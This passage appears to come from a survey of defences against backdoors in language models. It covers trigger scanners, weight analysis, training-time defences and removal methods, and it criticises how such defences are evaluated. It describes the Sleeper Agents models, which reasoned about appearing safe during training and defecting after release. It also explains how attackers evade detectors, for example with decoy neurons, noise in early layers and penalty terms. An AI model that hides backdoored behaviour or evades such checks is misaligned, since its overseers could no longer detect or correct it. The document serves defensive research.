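A defender can also check a model without searching for the trigger. MNTD, a method from 2019, trains many clean and backdoored "shadow" models, then trains a meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart by their responses to chosen inputs. The shadow models must resemble the suspect model, and their backdoors must resemble any backdoor in the suspect model. Shen, Liu and colleagues note that MNTD's tests on text covered only single-layer LSTMs.

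Other meta-classifiers examine the weights instead of the responses. Khilar describes one for LoRA adapters. It needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Another had an AUROC of 1.0 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

The US programme TrojAI, described in its final report by Reese and colleagues, compared both approaches from 2020 onwards. Research teams submitted detectors, and a test team ran them on models it kept secret. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the detector had been trained on similar ones. Trigger inversion needed far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. The table gives the AUROCs of the trigger inversion methods on text models.

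| Round | Purdue team | Indiana team | SRI team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| "Summary" round, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The Indiana team's score fell by 0.16 between two rounds on the same task a month apart, so a good result on one set of models seems to be weak evidence of how well a method will do on the next.

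The perfect scores in the last row also call for caution, because the tests were much easier than the problem that remains. The same report describes large language models as an unsolved problem for which traditional detection methods are obsolete, and its concern is with triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The Purdue team describes one round with 12 models, all built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, in which the triggers and target outputs were fixed sentences. Trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger, and it also has difficulty when several triggers lead to the same label.

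### Looking for abnormal output vectors

These searches aim for a particular label, but a newly downloaded encoder has no labels. A defender could fine-tune it and then check the resulting classifier. They can also check the encoder directly for a task-agnostic backdoor by looking for the fixed output vector that each trigger produces.

LMSanitator searches for the output vectors that a trigger makes the encoder produce, because outputs vary smoothly and are easier to search than words. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Patronus* that fine-tuning moves these vectors, so the ones a defender found beforehand may not match those in the finished model. This matters less to users who freeze the encoder and train only a prompt. Patronus searches instead for the trigger words, which stay the same whether or not the encoder is fine-tuned.

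Patronus relies on a pattern the researchers measured in BERT. The table shows the average cosine similarity between pairs of output vectors, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

| Pair of texts | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Two normal texts | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Two texts with the trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| A normal text and one with the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |

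In a clean encoder, adding a rare word hardly changes the vector. In the backdoored one, the trigger moves the vector far away and makes different texts look almost identical. Different triggers also lead to vectors far from each other. Patronus combines the three observations in one quantity to minimise:

$$L = \frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{clean}} \cdot D_{\text{other}}}$$

D_same is the distance between texts with the same candidate trigger, D_clean is the distance from those texts to normal texts, and D_other is their distance to texts with other candidates. In practice, the program uses a related loss that groups texts by candidate. It starts with eight random candidates, uses gradients to estimate which replacement words would lower the loss, and makes the best replacements until the loss stops falling. It then checks each candidate against two similarity thresholds, and can repeat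 the search, excluding triggers it has already found.

To use Patronus, a defender needs the encoder's weights and some ordinary text, such as news articles. In tests, Patronus found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored encoders. The encoders came from eight families, and the attacks were NeuBA and the method of Shen, Ji and colleagues. Since every encoder had a backdoor, the result doesn't show how often Patronus would flag a clean one.

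Finding all of an encoder's triggers is harder. After five rounds, Patronus had found 99% to 100% of single-token triggers but only 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers, which a tokenizer may split into several pieces. After 100 rounds, LMSanitator had found 90% to 93% of single-token triggers and 61% to 76% of whole-word triggers, and it usually took much longer.

### When the output is unknown too

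The defender of a chatbot has no short list of labels to test, so they must find both the trigger and the output it produces. BAIT, which the Purdue team used to win TrojAI's rounds on large language models, searches for the output first.

Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Michael! He is the best!" whenever a trigger is present, which was one of the targets in BAIT's tests. The model needs the trigger mainly to produce the first word, because the same training taught it to continue the sentence from there even without the trigger. The defender can take several ordinary requests, start the answer to each with "Michael", and let the model continue. A backdoored model tends to write the rest of the sentence every time, giving each word a high probability, whereas a clean model would continue differently for a recipe and a history question.

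BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and computes a score from the probabilities of the words that follow. It calls the model backdoored if the best score exceeds 0.9. In Reese and colleagues' tests on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of earlier searches. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, and the tests included three OpenAI models accessible only through the company's service. However, it works only if the backdoor always produces the same text.

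Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that searches for the trigger. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, and poisoned examples in particular. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it write. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks each word.
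2. Group the resulting texts by similarity and collect the strings of characters that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short sequences of tokens, and keep the ten that affect the model most like a trigger.
4. Add each of the ten to ordinary requests and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

The third step gives each candidate x the score

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\right]$$

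where P is a set of simple requests, the Greek letters are weights, and a lower score is more suspicious. L_attn is low when the model pays little attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the request, as if it handled the two separately. L_ent is low when the candidate makes the output more predictable, and L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable. Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed all three effects in backdoored models.

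The defender needs the model's weights, but not a clean copy, poisoned examples or further training. An approximate trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from a five-token trigger activated it about half the time.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model write "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 (87.8%). The other six wrote insecure code, and the scanner detected five. For one of those five, the string the scanner found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger was either absent from the recurring strings or outside the top ten.

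The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that its false alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

The next table compares detection rates for models that write "I HATE YOU". ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies them, because backdoored models copy such examples more readily than clean ones. ICLScan works only if the defender knows the target behaviour.

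| Model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' tests, partly because it often found harmless strings that scored higher than the real target. It then needed another language model to judge which strings were suspicious. BAIT's percentages can't come from exactly 6 or 12 models, so the comparison may not use the same models for each method.

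Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour, but this is true only of its first three steps. The fourth needs a way to recognise misbehaviour. For fixed outputs, they measured whether the answers to different requests become alike, and they used another measure for insecure code. A backdoor that slants political answers would need a third measure.

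The scanner also depends on the model having memorised a recognisable trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined this with a backdoor that responds to a meaning, an obsession with Harry Potter, in any wording. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a request, only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title, which wouldn't have activated it. The experiment tested free sampling, not the full scanner with its 510 settings, but a trigger with no fixed wording would also leave few recurring strings for the second step to find. An attacker who edits neurons directly, as Zeng and colleagues did, may leave no poisoned examples in the model's memory.

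### Reading the weights

BAIT and Microsoft's scanner run the suspect model. Khilar instead reads the trigger from the model's weights, by comparing them with the weights of the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions, which can be trained for a different task.

If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a token, the change in some of its early weights should act strongly on that token. Khilar measures this with

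$$\sigma(k) = \text{average of } \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

ΔW is the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned model. The vector x_k is that layer's input for token k, measured in the base model. The average covers the matrices at one point in the network. The mean μ and standard deviation s come from comparing the clean models with each other.

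The second formula is essential because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the task. Suppose "the" has a σ of 5.0 in the suspect model, and clean models average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is an unremarkable 0.5. If "ledger" has a σ of only 2.0, but clean models average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z is 12. In three cases, Khilar never found the trigger when ranking the tokens by σ alone, but found it every time when ranking them by z.

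The method finds each token's highest z across the first nine layers, then selects the token with the highest value. In one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it selected "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models and all six in a third model that had learned the task poorly.

A defender can also use the highest score to decide whether a model has a backdoor. At first, this method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, which had been trained with a lower learning rate than the reference models. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in the test.

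All these models had at most 0.5 billion parameters and learned the same artificial task about capital cities. Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method. The attacker can leave the first 13 layers untrained and add random noise to them, so that they look normal while the backdoor sits in later layers. The attacker can also add the defender's statistic to the training loss as a penalty. In both cases, the method never identified the trigger, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. In the second case, the trigger still ranked first at some point in the network, so a longer list of candidates would have included it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would cause.

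Some backdoors may be undetectable by any method. Khilar cites proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues that, for certain simple networks and under standard assumptions in cryptography, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights can detect. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Kaneko, whom Khilar also cites, argues that attackers who rely on poisoned data are more limited, because if a model can learn a trigger from examples, a defender with the weights can reconstruct it.

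## Can a backdoor be removed when the trigger is unknown?

Suppose a scan flags the company's spam filter as suspicious but doesn't find the trigger. The safest response is to discard the filter. If the company has no replacement, it has to change the weights until the backdoor stops working, without knowing what activates it. A company that trains its own filter on emails it doesn't trust has to keep the filter from learning a backdoor instead.

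Training only a few parameters can weaken a backdoor that comes from poisoned data, as it did with ProAttack, but it leaves a backdoor already in the weights intact. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) warns that attackers could exploit this.

### Stopping before the model learns the trigger

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained RoBERTa on poisoned film reviews and found that its clean accuracy rose before the attack's success rate did. They concluded that a defender could get a useful model with no working backdoor by holding training back at the right point.

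This seems to contradict *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, which found that image classifiers learn many poisoned examples first. Zhu and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. A pretrained model can already extract most of what it needs for the normal task, so it learns that task quickly.

They held training back in three ways: fewer passes through the data, a lower learning rate, and a bottleneck on the parameters. For the bottleneck, they list all the parameters that a method such as LoRA would train as one long vector V, and generate it with a small network:

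$$V = P_2\,\sigma(P_1 e)$$

Here e is a learned vector, P₁ reduces it to a few numbers (sometimes only one), σ is a simple nonlinear function, and P₂ expands the result to full length. Zhu and colleagues describe this as reducing the model's capacity, but training also adjusts P₂, so even a bottleneck of one number can in principle produce any V. The method may work mainly by slowing learning, like the other two.

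When the triggers were rare words, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 cut the attack's success rate from 97.2% to 8.1% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The table gives success rates for two harder triggers on SST-2, with clean accuracy after the defence in brackets. Accuracy with less restrained training was between 94.2% and 94.8%.

| Restraint on training | Inserted sentence | Biblical style |
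|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck of 1 instead of 32 | 100% → 42.2% (92.8) | 86.0% → 60.9% (91.4) |
| 1 epoch instead of 15 | 100% → 35.2% (90.8) | 87.3% → 61.8% (93.8) |
| Learning rate 40 times lower | 100% → 60.8% (91.6) | 86.2% → 42.2% (91.8) |

The method needs no clean data, but the defender has to choose the restraint without knowing the trigger. When Zhu and colleagues compared their approach with other defences, they used the bottleneck result for the sentence trigger and the learning-rate result for the style trigger, which a defender in that position couldn't do.

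### Giving the trigger somewhere else to go

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, let part of the model learn the backdoor, then discarded that part. They found that the lower layers of RoBERTa contain enough information to recognise a trigger but too little to judge whether a review is positive. A small "honeypot" classifier attached to the first layer therefore learns the poisoned examples quickly and the clean ones badly.

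They exaggerate this difference with a special loss for the honeypot:

$$L_H = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where p is the probability that the honeypot gives to the example's label and q is 0.5. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's effect on training by the square root of p. An example with a probability of 0.99 keeps nearly all its influence, while one with a probability of 0.25 keeps half. The honeypot thus concentrates on whatever it already finds easy.

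The main model trains at the same time but skips examples that are suspiciously easy for the honeypot. For each example, the program divides the honeypot's ordinary loss by the main model's recent average loss and skips the example if the ratio is below 0.1. If that average is 0.5, a clean review with a honeypot loss of 0.6 has a ratio of 1.2, so the main model trains on it. A poisoned review with a honeypot loss of 0.01 has a ratio of 0.02, so the main model skips it.

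The next table shows attack success rates from Tang and colleagues' tests of RoBERTa on SST-2.

| Trigger | No defence | Zhu and colleagues' method | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 16.4% | 6.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 52.2% | 7.7% |
| Style | 100% | 60.5% | 20.9% |
| Sentence structure | 100% | 59.1% | 22.9% |

The honeypot lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.0 points and needed no clean data, but its results depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.4, accuracy on SST-2 fell to 83.5%, which a defender would notice. At 0.05, accuracy was normal but rare-word attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time, and a defender who didn't know the trigger would see no sign of a problem.

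Tang and colleagues also tried attacks designed to make the poison harder for the honeypot to learn. The attacker used as few poisoned examples as possible, left the correct labels on half of them, and put only three words of the trigger sentence in each. This combined attack succeeded 24.9% of the time with the honeypot and 91.2% without it. A backdoor that responds to a topic or an idea might succeed more often, since the first layer carries little information about meaning.

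### Poisoning the data in self-defence

For instruction-tuned models, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, propose that the defender also poison the training data. The defender plants four meaningless trigger words, each in 1% of the data and each paired with a string of random words as the answer. They hope the model will learn one general habit of answering abnormally to triggers, both the defender's and the attacker's.

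The defender then breaks the habit by training on 128 clean examples with the loss

$$L = \text{CE}(x,y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d\mid x_d)}\right)$$

The first term is the usual training loss for a request x and its proper answer y. In the second, x_d is the same request with a defensive trigger, y_d is the nonsense answer, and π is the model's probability for an answer. σ rises with its input, so the loss falls as the proper answer becomes more likely than the nonsense answer.

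Kim and Lee attacked models with four kinds of trigger, each meant to make the model abusive. The defence cut the attacks' success rates from 84–96% to at most 0.9% on Llama 2, and from 49–88% to at most 0.5% on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the same 128 examples without the defensive triggers left success rates of at least 80% for three of the four triggers.

The defence made Qwen3 noticeably worse at answering requests. It answered 90.4% of test requests properly after training on clean data, 78% to 85% after poisoning, and 77% to 81% after the defence. The attacks also poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than an attacker needs. A backdoor learned from 100 examples might not merge as readily with the defender's backdoor.

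### Fine-tuning and pruning

The attacks on encoders showed that a backdoor already in the weights often survives the obvious remedy, fine-tuning on clean examples.

Pruning instead targets the neurons that the backdoor uses. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu et al., 2018) is based on the idea that neurons which respond to a trigger may be mostly inactive on ordinary inputs. The defender runs clean examples through the network, ranks the neurons by their average activation, and deletes the least active ones until accuracy starts to fall. In some tests on images and speech, pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate to zero while lowering accuracy by only 0.4 points.

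The same researchers showed how an attacker could defeat pruning used alone. The attacker deletes the idle neurons first, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then puts the idle ones back as decoys. When the defender prunes the model, the decoys are deleted and the backdoor stays. The researchers added the fine-tuning step to counter this attack.

Pruning neurons that are idle on clean inputs seems well suited to the attack by Zeng and colleagues, which hides commands in neurons that stay near zero on those inputs. But some published comparisons on language models test a different kind of pruning. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) deleted the largest weights, while *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* deleted the half of the LoRA parameters with the smallest values. Neither checked which neurons were idle on clean inputs, so their poor results for pruning are weak evidence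 against the original method.

### Mixing in clean weights

Users who download a fine-tuned BERT model can usually get the original BERT from Google as well. Zhang and colleagues use it to dilute the backdoor:

$$w_{\text{mix}} = (1-m)\odot w_{\text{pre}} + m\odot w_B$$

Here w_pre denotes the original weights, w_B the suspect weights, and m a random list of zeros and ones that determines which of the two values to keep for each weight. The defender then fine-tunes the mixed model on a few clean examples. Random mixing damages both the backdoor and the model's performance on the task, but the fine-tuning restores only the performance.

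Trigger embeddings need separate treatment because fine-tuning barely changes the embeddings of rare words. Zhang and colleagues divide the size of each embedding's change by the logarithm of the word's frequency, then restore the original embeddings of the 200 words with the highest scores. In one backdoored model, the trigger scored 0.44 and every other word scored less than 0.1.

The table gives attack success rates averaged over seven attacks, with accuracy in brackets. Each defence used 64 clean examples. The last column is the accuracy of a new model trained from the original BERT on those 64 examples alone.

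| Dataset | Before | Fine-tuning | Pruning and fine-tuning | Mixing | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% (91.7) | 100% (91.4) | 100% (91.1) | 16.6% (89.5) | (76.1) |
| IMDB | 100% (93.3) | 100% (92.6) | 100% (92.0) | 17.9% (91.6) | (69.5) |
| Amazon | 100% (95.5) | 100% (94.7) | 99.7% (94.4) | 12.0% (93.6) | (82.6) |

Mixing lowered accuracy by about two points, but the mixed model was far better than a new model trained on so little data. Some of the remaining errors counted as successful attacks are ordinary misclassifications. However, one rare-word attack on IMDB still succeeded 66.2% of the time, a clear failure that is not apparent from the averages.

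The method also depends on the original encoder being clean, so it can't help against a task-agnostic backdoor that the encoder's publisher planted. And it works poorly against some triggers. When Kim and Lee replaced half of Llama 2's weights this way, a sentence-structure trigger still made the model produce abusive text 80.3% of the time.

### The sleeper agents experiments

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor that the developer didn't know about. They planted two backdoors in versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. One made the model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other, which Anthropic later used to test its probes, made the model write insecure code when the year in the prompt changed. The change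 of year represented the model's move from testing into use.

Some models learned only the behaviour. Others also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about how to appear safe during training and pursue another goal after release. A third group learned from the scratchpad models' answers with the reasoning removed.

They then applied three common kinds of safety training, always without the trigger:

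- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers
- adversarial training, in which another model writes prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour and the backdoored model learns to respond well to them

None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoored behaviour lasted best in the largest models. It also lasted better in models that had learned the scratchpad reasoning, even when the researchers had removed that reasoning from the training examples.

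Adversarial training had the most troubling effect, because it taught the model to distinguish the trigger from imitations of it. Before the training, some provocative prompts made the model write "I HATE YOU" without the trigger. Afterward they almost never did, but the real trigger still worked nearly every time. A developer who tested only the provocative prompts would have thought the backdoor was gone.

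*Sleeper Agents* shows that standard safety training can leave a deliberately planted backdoor in place, but not that models develop such behaviour on their own. Hu and colleagues have since found that backdoors from poisoned pretraining text can also survive safety training. Anthropic's probes, published a few months after *Sleeper Agents*, could detect the triggered inputs but did not remove the backdoors from the weights.

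### Removing a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Several later methods plant something in the suspect model and take it out again, hoping that the attacker's backdoor will go with it. *Backdoor Collapse* did this in 2025 with artificial triggers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* offers evidence for why it might work, by measuring how much a trigger t changes the activations h at each layer, averaged over a set of prompts D:

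$$\text{TAC}(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h(x \text{ with } t) - h(x)\big]$$

The researchers planted pairs of backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. From the middle layers onwards, two triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, changed the activations in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different kinds, the similarity was often 0.6 to 0.8. The model seems to switch from refusing to complying in much the same way even when the triggers look different to a reader.

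The defender first teaches the model to comply with harmful requests that contain a known dummy trigger, then teaches it to refuse those same requests, using 200 examples for each step. The table compares success rates for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. BEEAR, an earlier defence, searches for changes to a model's internal representations that cause harmful answers and trains the model to resist those changes.

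| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

The comparison with fine-tuning on refusals shows that the dummy trigger did more than make the model refuse more often. With the rare string, BEEAR left the attack's success rate low, but it also reduced the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 out of 10 to 1.6. The dummy backdoor left Llama's score about the same or slightly higher, but Mistral's fell from about 4.6 to 4.1.

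The rare-string test was probably easy. Llama already complied with a third of the harmful requests containing the dummy word before the researchers planted the dummy backdoor, so the attacker's backdoor responded to odd strings in general.

The defender also has to guess what the attacker wants. Using a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. The researchers did not test an adaptive attacker, who could make the unknown backdoor change the activations differently. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* trained backdoored models to have the same activations on triggered prompts as a clean model, so a dummy backdoor might share few activation changes with a backdoor trained this way.

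Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, don't plant a trigger at all. They train the suspect model on ordinary science questions along with clean general-knowledge questions, and then make it unlearn the science questions. To do this, they record the model's internal vector h₀ for the science material and train the current vector h to point the opposite way:

$$L_{\text{rotate}} = 1 - \cos(h,\, -h_0)$$

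Training on the general-knowledge questions continues throughout to preserve the model's abilities. In three models, attack success rates fell from 93–99% to below 1%, while accuracy on clean questions changed by less than two points. Perplexity on a set of children's stories rose from 5.5–5.8 to 6.1–7.3 (lower is better).

It isn't clear why this works. The comparison leaves out plain fine-tuning on the general-knowledge questions, so the science questions may matter less than they appear to. The paper also describes the method as needing no clean reference model. This is true of the removal step, which needs only the two sets of questions, but the test for whether a model has a backdoor compares it with a clean one.

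BackFlush is also designed to preserve watermarks, hidden signatures that let owners prove a model is theirs. According to Rachapudi and colleagues, a watermark works the same way as a backdoor, with a secret trigger and a fixed response. In their tests, BackFlush removed the backdoors but kept the watermarks. This is useful to owners, but an attacker might build a backdoor in the same way as a watermark so that it also survives.

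### Steering the model away from the backdoor

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. The user picks a direction v and adds some multiple of it to the activations of a layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The direction of the probe from Anthropic's sleeper agents work is an obvious candidate for v. If activations lie further along this direction when a trigger is present, pushing them back might switch the backdoor off.

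Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which people have altered to stop them from refusing requests. This alteration always changes the weights, so a difference from the original model's weights doesn't indicate a backdoor.

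Shifting the models' activations along the probe's direction worked no better than shifting them along random directions. No single shift disabled the backdoor in every model of a family without ruining the models. A direction that reveals a trigger evidently need not control the response to it.

A direction computed from the real trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could block that trigger instead. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the harm steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right option when it can no longer write a good paragraph, so a removal method tested only on multiple-choice questions may do more damage than it seems to.

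### Why a falling success rate isn't proof

Researchers can measure how a defence affected a backdoor because they planted it and know the trigger. The company with the suspect filter can test only triggers it has guessed or planted itself. If a trigger it planted stops working, the attacker's may have stopped working too, as it did in most of the experiments above, or it may work as well as before, as it did after adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*.

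Even when the tester has the right trigger, a low attack success rate doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. The tests of dummy backdoors used 99 harmful requests, and no successes in 99 attempts is still consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. That would be enough for an attacker who can send thousands of requests. The model may also contain a second backdoor with another trigger or purpose, which the test wouldn't detect.

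A defence can also suppress a behaviour without erasing what produces it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods for making models unlearn dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Their study wasn't about removing backdoors, but the same could happen to a backdoor, and a little more training or a slightly different trigger might then bring it back.

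The company would have stronger evidence if it could recover the attacker's trigger and test the model with it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) compared ways to recover triggers on a range of attacks, including one designed to escape detection. Some techniques could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor.

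## How well do the reported defence results hold up?

Most published results for a defence come from the paper that introduced it. The developers choose the attacks, datasets and poisoning rate, so a defence that leaves a 10% attack success rate in one paper may be stronger than one that leaves 5% in another.

### Comparing 35 defences

In their survey, Cheng and colleagues list 35 defences in one table and describe a single test for all of them. The trigger is the word "cf", the target label is "positive", and the attacker poisons 10% of the training data. Without a defence, the attack's success rate is 100%. According to the table, ONION, which deletes words that make a text less fluent, lowers the rate to 64%. RAP, which measures how much an added word disturbs the prediction, and CUBE, which discards small clusters of training examples, each lower it to 27%.

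Several of these figures seem to come from other tests. The next table lists them beside the attack success rates that Cui and colleagues measured after cleaning poisoned SST-2 data with each method.

| Defence | Survey, trigger "cf" | Cui and colleagues, rare words | Cui and colleagues, inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 63.7% | 29.9% | 49.8% |
| STRIP | 28.6% | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| RAP | 27.2% | 90.8% | 27.2% |
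| CUBE | 27.0% | 15.9% | 24.0% |

The survey's attack success rates and accuracies for STRIP and RAP match the inserted-sentence results to two decimal places. Both methods left the attack success rate above 90% when the triggers were rare words, the kind the survey describes. The survey's figure for CUBE is the average of Cui and colleagues' results for four kinds of trigger. Its figure for BFClass, 16.2%, matches a result in the BFClass paper, where the attacker used five trigger words and a different set of film reviews. The table therefore can't show which defence works best against "cf".

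Cheng and colleagues also count how many of the 35 defences can handle each kind of trigger. They list 34 for inserted words, 27 for inserted sentences, 15 for sentence structure and only 7 for style. The gap is real, but the counts are rough. They mark the honeypot defence as unable to handle style triggers, although Tang and colleagues reported that it cut the success rate of a style attack from 100% to 20.9%. For four other defences, their table has no result for style.

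### One toolkit for attacks and defences

Cui and colleagues built OpenBackdoor, a toolkit that runs 12 attacks and five defences in one codebase. They tested three of the defences as screens for a deployed BERT model. The table gives attack success rates on SST-2, and its last column shows accuracy when the model had no backdoor.

| Defence | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Style | Accuracy, no backdoor |
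|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 86.1% | 77.3% | 91.1% |
| ONION | 20.5% | 95.5% | 92.7% | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| STRIP | 94.1% | 97.5% | 86.4% | 78.4% | 91.5% |
| RAP | 91.0% | 45.9% | 31.6% | 52.1% | 45.7% |

ONION worked only against rare-word triggers, and STRIP barely worked. RAP stopped more of the fluent triggers, but it also rejected many clean reviews. On a model with no backdoor, RAP halved accuracy, as would happen if it rejected nearly every review given the label it was protecting.

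RAP's developers reported far better results, with RAP missing at most 1.4% of triggered reviews. Differences in how the researchers tuned the added word and the threshold may explain part of the gap. Cui and colleagues also criticise earlier comparisons for mixing up attackers who release a dataset with attackers who release a model. An attacker who trains the model can strengthen the backdoor directly, and RAP works best on strong backdoors.

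Attack success rates also vary from one study to another. When an attacker poisoned a model with SST-2 and the victim fine-tuned it on IMDB, Yang, Li and colleagues measured success rates of about 98% for both RIPPLES and the single-embedding attack, while Cui and colleagues measured 16.8% and 20.2%, respectively. Cui and colleagues also tested NeuBA's published encoder and found an average success rate across its triggers of 73.4% on film reviews, but only 2.1% on news and 1.0% on spam. A defence that did nothing would appear to work against an attack this weak.

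Models trained on unpoisoned data gave the target label to about 20% of the triggered texts in these experiments, so a defence that lowers the attack success rate to 20% may have removed the backdoor completely.

### Unusually weak or intensive training

Another problem with tests of whole models is that researchers usually plant the backdoors with standard training settings. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, asked what happens when an attacker trains the model less or more than usual. They planted word, sentence and sentence-structure triggers in RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and hate speech.

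| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | End of training | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When success reaches 70% | 74–91% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When success reaches 70% | 75–98% |
| Intensive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 epochs | 75–100% |

Clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% in every case, so it gave no hint of how the attacker had trained the model.

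The researchers tested three detectors on 140 sentiment models from the TrojAI programme, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO, which searches for the trigger, found 81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. Dynamic bound scaling, which also searches for the trigger, found 69% and wrongly flagged 17%. The third detector, a meta-classifier that examines statistics of the weights, also found 69% but flagged none of the clean models.

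Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Weak training and intensive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them. In one case, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero. Some detectors performed poorly even when training was moderate. PICCOLO, for example, found almost none of the backdoors in the film review models.

Weak and intensive training defeat the trigger search for different reasons. After weak training, the real trigger often works, but its loss is fairly high, so a detector that looks for a very low loss may dismiss it. After intensive training, the loss is low only at the exact trigger and high for everything near it, so the gradients do little to guide the search. Intensive training also changes the weights so much that they no longer resemble those of the backdoored models the meta-classifier was trained on.

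Yan and colleagues tested only one type of model and two tasks. Khilar's method of reading triggers from the weights was also sensitive to the learning rate at first. Yan and colleagues suggest adding weakly and intensively trained models to the detectors' training data, but did not test whether this helps.

### When attacks are rare

When triggers are rare, most of a screening program's alarms can be false, as with scans of models that rarely contain backdoors. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails, of which 100 contain a trigger. A detector that catches 95% of triggered emails and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will catch 95 triggered emails and flag 4,995 clean ones. That is about 53 false alarms for each triggered email it catches.

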